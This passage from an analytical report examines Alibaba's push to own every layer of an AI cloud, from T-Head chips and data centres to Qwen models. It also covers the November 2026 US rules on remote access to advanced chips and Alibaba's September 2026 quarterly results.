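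National clouds are a weaker force so far. China's three state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, each have about 1 percent of the world market. Many governments want data about their citizens to stay in the country, which helps local providers, but a foreign giant can often meet this requirement by building a data centre there. Rules on data-centre ownership would therefore limit the giants more than rules on location. In *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the researcher Chen Jing names tighter data-sovereignty rules as one reason Chinese clouds are expanding abroad.

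Falling costs could help smaller companies too. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient to run within a year. If everyone's costs fell that fast, a provider could serve today's demand with a tenth of the machines. But Wu said in 2025 that token use was doubling every two to three months, or growing 16-fold to 64-fold a year. At that pace, clouds would still need more chips than before, even with a tenfold saving. Such rapid growth rarely lasts, and once it slows, cheaper tokens will start to favour smaller companies.

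### The American chip rules of November 2026

The United States already barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. The companies could still rent time on those chips in data centres abroad, which the new rules are meant to prevent.

Reports differ on whether the rules are in force. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Faces Proposed U.S. Chip Curbs as Cloud Growth Comes Into Focus* (2026) calls them a draft. The Commerce Department's own text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an "interim final rule", which takes effect on publication, though the agency may amend it after collecting comments. The bureau filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Comments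 are open until 19 January 2027.

Under the main provision, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials will judge applications case by case. A data centre that already provided such a service has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use.

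The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Linked data centres count together. Wu was talking about super AI clouds with millions of processors, so a supplier would need a licence to rent a Chinese company anything close to one abroad.

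A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The exemption gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google an advantage over local and Chinese competitors in some of the countries where cloud companies are expanding. The bureau also made it harder for factories to produce advanced chips for designers in restricted countries, which may affect Chinese cloud companies that design their own chips.

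### One world market or two?

The rules make two partly separate markets more likely. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that "all Chinese players" would have to rely on domestic chips, and Wu is also counting on Alibaba's own chips. American clouds will keep using chips that Chinese companies cannot freely buy or rent. As the two groups build on different chips and the software written for them, large customers will probably find it harder to move from one group to the other.

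Alibaba's business was already mostly domestic. JPMorgan estimated that AI services abroad brought in less than 10 percent of its cloud revenue, according to EconoTimes. The split won't be complete, since Chinese clouds can still install Chinese chips in other countries and compete for customers in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Europe. It is uncertain whether they can make enough chips for both China and export.

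Wu's prediction of five or six clouds is therefore most likely to come true with three American clouds and two or three Chinese ones. A company in Chicago or Shanghai would then have only about three realistic choices, and its government would largely determine which ones.

### The power of a few clouds

Concern about having so few operators dates back to the forecast itself. In December 2006, Romerican posted *Sun CTO Predicts Internet Consolidation Endgame* on the technology forum Slashdot, and took Papadopoulos to be describing an internet that was "no longer competitive". The Microsoft author was less worried and thought computing companies could learn from the customer care and billing of gas and electricity suppliers. That reply leaves out the regulators who, in many countries, control what such suppliers may charge and require them to serve everyone. Wu also likened tokens to electricity,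 but he didn't say in the speech who would regulate the AI clouds that produce them.

Unlike an electricity company, a full-stack AI cloud would compete with many of its customers, which would give it another kind of power over them. It could sell computing to an AI laboratory while training a rival model, and it would set the price of that computing, one of the laboratory's largest costs. Open-weight models offer some protection, since a customer can run the same model on another cloud if one has spare capacity.

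Concentration also gives governments power. The November rules require data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers, which makes cloud companies responsible for enforcing American policy on who may train advanced models. With only a few clouds, a government could more easily stop a dangerous training run, but it could just as easily cut off a company or country for reasons unrelated to safety.

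## How far has Alibaba got in building the whole stack?

Alibaba sells products at every layer of the stack, from chips to applications, but it trails the world's leaders in chips, models and size. Its cloud business is doing best, with revenue up 53 percent in a year and profit rising faster. The unit that develops Qwen and its applications loses more than the cloud business earns. In November 2026 Wu warned that Alibaba may lower its data-centre target because of the new American export rules.

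### Chips

Alibaba set up its chip-design unit, T-Head, in 2018. Its first AI chip, the Hanguang 800 of 2019, was for inference (running already trained models). Around 2020 T-Head began work on a more general chip that could also train models, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Plans Spinoff of Chip Arm T-Head Amid AI Boom* (2026). T-Head now sells its AI chips under the name Zhenwu.

Yicai Global's *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip* rated an early chip, the Zhenwu 810E, above Nvidia's A800 and about level with its H20. Nvidia made both of its chips weaker than its best ones to comply with American export limits. The H20 has about 15 percent of the raw calculating speed of Nvidia's H100, but its large memory makes it useful for inference.

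T-Head released the M890 in May 2026 and announced the V900 in September. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* puts the V900 at three times the M890's performance and schedules mass production for the first quarter of 2027. This is Alibaba's own performance figure and may not apply equally to every kind of work. For example, the V900 supports a four-bit number format, which speeds up inference but is harder to use in training.

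A model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) also have to fit in the chips' memory. Each V900 holds 216 gigabytes. Alibaba's newest large model, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, so storing them at one byte each would take at least 12 V900s. A model with 10 trillion, the top of the range Alibaba plans for its next generations, would need at least 47. Large models therefore run on many chips at once, and T-Head's current server makes 128 M890s work as a single computer, according to TrendForce.

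T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, and more than 60 percent of them were serving outside customers through Alibaba Cloud, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. The total had reached 560,000 by the M890's launch. That is a real business, but Wu has said that the world's agents will need clouds with millions of processors. If each T-Head chip is about as fast as an H20, the 560,000 together have the raw speed of roughly 84,000 H100s.

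Reports differ on whether T-Head's chips can already train the largest models. Ganglani quotes Wu as saying in November that the current chips "are already capable of fully supporting" such training. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that Alibaba is already using its own chips to train the next Qwen model, but that Wu expects them to fully support "ultra-large-scale" training only by the first quarter of 2027. The later date is safer to rely on because it coincides with the V900's release.

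### Data centres

In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend RMB 380 billion (about $53 billion at the time) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies* reported that by November Wu had called the plan a bit conservative. 每日经济新闻 reported that Alibaba had spent RMB 190 billion of it by the middle of 2026. Even if all of the group's capital expenditure in the following quarter counted toward the plan, the total would be about RMB 240 billion, or 63 percent, with well over a year left.

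Wu has also set two targets for 2032. In his 2025 speech he forecast that Alibaba Cloud's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. In September 2026 he said their capacity would pass 20 gigawatts (GW) by 2032. The two targets may describe the same plan, which would mean Alibaba had about 2 GW in 2022. That is plausible given Goldman Sachs's estimate of 5 to 6 GW today. The targets can be compared only roughly, because a data centre doesn't run at full power all the time.

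每日经济新闻 reported Goldman's view that Alibaba would need to add 1 to 2 GW a year to reach the target. That looks too low. Going from 5 or 6 GW in September 2026 to 20 GW at the end of 2032 would require adding 2.2 to 2.4 GW a year. At 2 GW a year Alibaba would reach only about 18 GW, and at 1 GW about 12.

Goldman thought the cost of RMB 200 billion to 300 billion a year (roughly $30 billion to $45 billion) was manageable because Alibaba can lease some sites and share others with partners. Citi made a similar assumption about partners and forecast capital expenditure of RMB 258 billion in 2027 and more than RMB 280 billion in each of the following two years. Both estimates predate the American rules of November.

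Alibaba seems to have enough demand so far. Wang Zhaoyang, who runs its data centres, said in August that hardly any of their AI chips were idle. Wu said a worldwide shortage of data-centre equipment was limiting growth.

### Models and the "Android" promise

Alibaba reported in September that Qwen3.8-Max had raised its score on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests of a model's abilities, from 40 to 45 during its month of automated self-improvement. Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's model 65 in "Claude Fable 5.2 (max)" (November 2026). The month's work closed a fifth of the gap between 40 and 65. Nobody can tell from one run whether later rounds would gain as much.

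The score of 45 also no longer belongs to Alibaba's newest model. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) reports that Alibaba has released Qwen4-Max, with improvements in coding and agent work. Alibaba said on 22 September that Qwen 4 was still in training, and *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) dates the release to that same month.

In the 2025 speech Wu said Alibaba would keep Qwen open and make it the Android of the AI era. Google lets any phone maker use Android's basic code for free, which helped make Android the world's most common phone operating system. Open-weight models can spread in a similar way. By September 2025 developers had built about 170,000 models on top of Qwen and Wan, Alibaba's family of video models, according to Alibaba Group.

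The promise has not covered all of Alibaba's best models, though. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, the flagship it presented at the same conference, only through its own services and did not publish the weights, although some reports call it an open model. It did publish weights for Qwen3-Omni, which handles sound and video as well as text, and for Qwen3-VL, which reads images. Keeping the top model closed gives customers a reason to pay Alibaba, but it also makes developers who want the best Qwen model depend on one supplier.

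Google makes a similar compromise with Android. It gives away the core but requires a licence for its app store and its own apps, which most phone makers outside China need. Alibaba has no equivalent hold over people who download Qwen, since they can run it on a rival's cloud.

Developers can also choose a different open model. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", used Artificial Analysis scores to rank Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the best model with downloadable weights. Qwen may still be the easier choice for someone who needs a small or specialized model, because the family is so large. But Android became dominant partly because phone makers had few good alternatives, and developers choosing an open model have several.

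### The September 2026 quarter

Alibaba reported its July to September 2026 results on 19 November. Since the previous quarter, it has grouped T-Head with the cloud business, and the Qwen laboratory with the Qwen consumer app and office software, according to its *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026). The figures below come from 饶.

| Item | July–September 2026 | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue, including T-Head | RMB 60.97 billion | up 53% |
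| AI products within that revenue | RMB 17.92 billion | at least doubled |
| Cloud profit (adjusted EBITA) | RMB 8.84 billion | up 121% |
| Revenue of AI laboratory and applications | RMB 4.44 billion | up 51% |
| Loss of AI laboratory and applications (adjusted EBITA) | RMB 10.50 billion | up from RMB 3.44 billion |
| Group capital expenditure | RMB 50.48 billion | up 60% |
| Group free cash flow | minus RMB 34.47 billion | larger outflow |

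Adjusted EBITA is profit before interest, tax and the amortisation of intangible assets such as acquired patents. It also excludes some other items, including share awards to staff, but it is calculated after subtracting depreciation, the gradual loss of value of assets such as servers and chips. Most of the quarter's RMB 50.48 billion of capital expenditure will therefore reduce adjusted EBITA in later years.

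Together, the cloud business and the AI laboratory and applications unit lost RMB 1.7 billion. Combining their results is useful because the unit presumably buys much of its computing from the cloud, so part of its spending would be the cloud's revenue. The unit spent about RMB 3.40 for every RMB 1 it took in. Alibaba attributed the unit's larger loss to investment in AI capabilities and the rising cost of running the Qwen app, which had passed 300 million monthly users earlier in the year. More use of a free assistant raises costs immediately, while any income from it may come much later.

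The unit's loss narrowed from RMB 13.9 billion in the previous quarter. Over the same period, the cloud's profit margin rose from 12 percent to 14.5 percent. Its revenue from outside customers grew 64 percent in a year. AI products brought in 29 percent of cloud revenue, so the growth no longer comes only from ordinary storage and servers.

Online shopping pays for much of this. Alibaba's e-commerce business made an adjusted profit of RMB 38.85 billion, over four times as much as the cloud business, helped mainly by smaller losses on rapid delivery. But its income from merchants' advertising and services fell 5 percent, or rose 1 percent if a merchant support programme is left out. The group also had RMB 474.5 billion in cash and liquid investments at the end of June, before subtracting its debts, and raised HK$80 billion by selling shares in August. It could sustain the current outflow for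 more than three years, although investors might lose patience sooner.

### What Wu said on 19 November

Wu told analysts that governments' policies on computing had changed greatly and that Alibaba might lower both the 20 GW target and its capital expenditure, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He gave no new figure. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 percent next year, down from the current 53 percent, and to return to 50 percent or more in 2028 as T-Head's production increases.

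Yicai Global reported that Alibaba is moving past its period of heaviest investment. TMTPost and 饶 reported instead that the heaviest investment will come in 2027 and the first half of 2028, which fits better with Wu's forecast that cash flow will turn positive only in the second half of 2028.

Wu kept the goal of more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, with a profit margin of 20 percent. The cloud business takes in about $36 billion a year, so reaching $100 billion would require growth of roughly 30 percent a year. Growth would actually have to be faster than that, because the $36 billion includes sales to other parts of Alibaba. If Wu's growth forecasts come true, they would probably be enough to meet the goal.

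The revenue goal is harder to reconcile with a smaller building programme. Based on Goldman's estimate of capacity, Alibaba's cloud earns about $6.6 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, Alibaba would need 15 GW to earn $100 billion a year, which is about the capacity it would have reached by the end of 2030 with steady progress towards the old target. If it builds less, it will have to earn more from each gigawatt, perhaps by selling more finished AI services and renting out fewer bare machines.

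### Is it better to own every layer?

Wu argues for owning every layer on grounds of cost and supply. A cloud company that buys chips from Nvidia also pays for Nvidia's profit. Wu expects margins in Alibaba's cloud and AI businesses to improve significantly by 2028 as T-Head's chips replace purchased ones. Designing a chip is expensive, so the saving depends on making it in large numbers.

The new American rules strengthened the supply argument. Wu expects T-Head to provide the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. A Chinese cloud company without its own chip designs can buy from other domestic makers, but it has to compete with other buyers for their output.

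Alibaba still doesn't control its whole chip supply. T-Head relies on other companies to manufacture its chips, and the November rules cover those factories too. 饶 attributes the rise in Alibaba's capital expenditure partly to higher prices for chip components. Alibaba plans to keep buying inference chips from several makers.

Owning several layers can also help engineers improve them together. In one experiment, Qwen3.8-Max worked for more than 60 hours on the design of bus modules, the parts that carry data around a chip. Alibaba Cloud reports that the model cut the chip area by 42 percent without reducing performance. The result is promising for one component, but Alibaba could do the same work with another company's model.

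Building the whole stack has drawbacks too. If T-Head's chips fall behind, Qwen's developers may have to train on slower machines than their foreign rivals use. Alibaba also has to decide who gets scarce chips. Wu said T-Head's best products will go first to Alibaba's own model development and a few close partners, which could leave other cloud customers waiting. The plan to list T-Head separately on the stock market may worsen this conflict, since outside shareholders would want it to sell to whoever pays most.

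The models depend on a small number of skilled people, and Alibaba has repeatedly reorganised their teams. Lin Junyang, who led the Qwen language models, left in early 2026. Alibaba created a new AI business group under Wu in March and merged two model teams in June. It named Liu Dayiheng head of the language-model project only in September, about six months after Lin left. The releases of Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max suggest that the work continued without serious interruption. But much of the research behind them may predate the changes, so any damage could take longer to appear.

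The arguments about cost and supply are much stronger for chips and data centres than for models. American rules can keep Nvidia's best chips away from Alibaba, but they don't stop it from running Kimi or another open Chinese model on its cloud. It could do that without paying for its own laboratory.

Wu answers that the most valuable products will come from combining models closely with their uses, and Alibaba has shops, maps and travel services where it can try this. The early results are mixed. In August Alibaba said that 250 million people had tried shopping through the Qwen app's agent, but 饶 found it still unproven how often the agent completes tasks and produces sales. Several merchants also said that Alibaba's AI tools had disappointed them because product images came out distorted and some features cost money.
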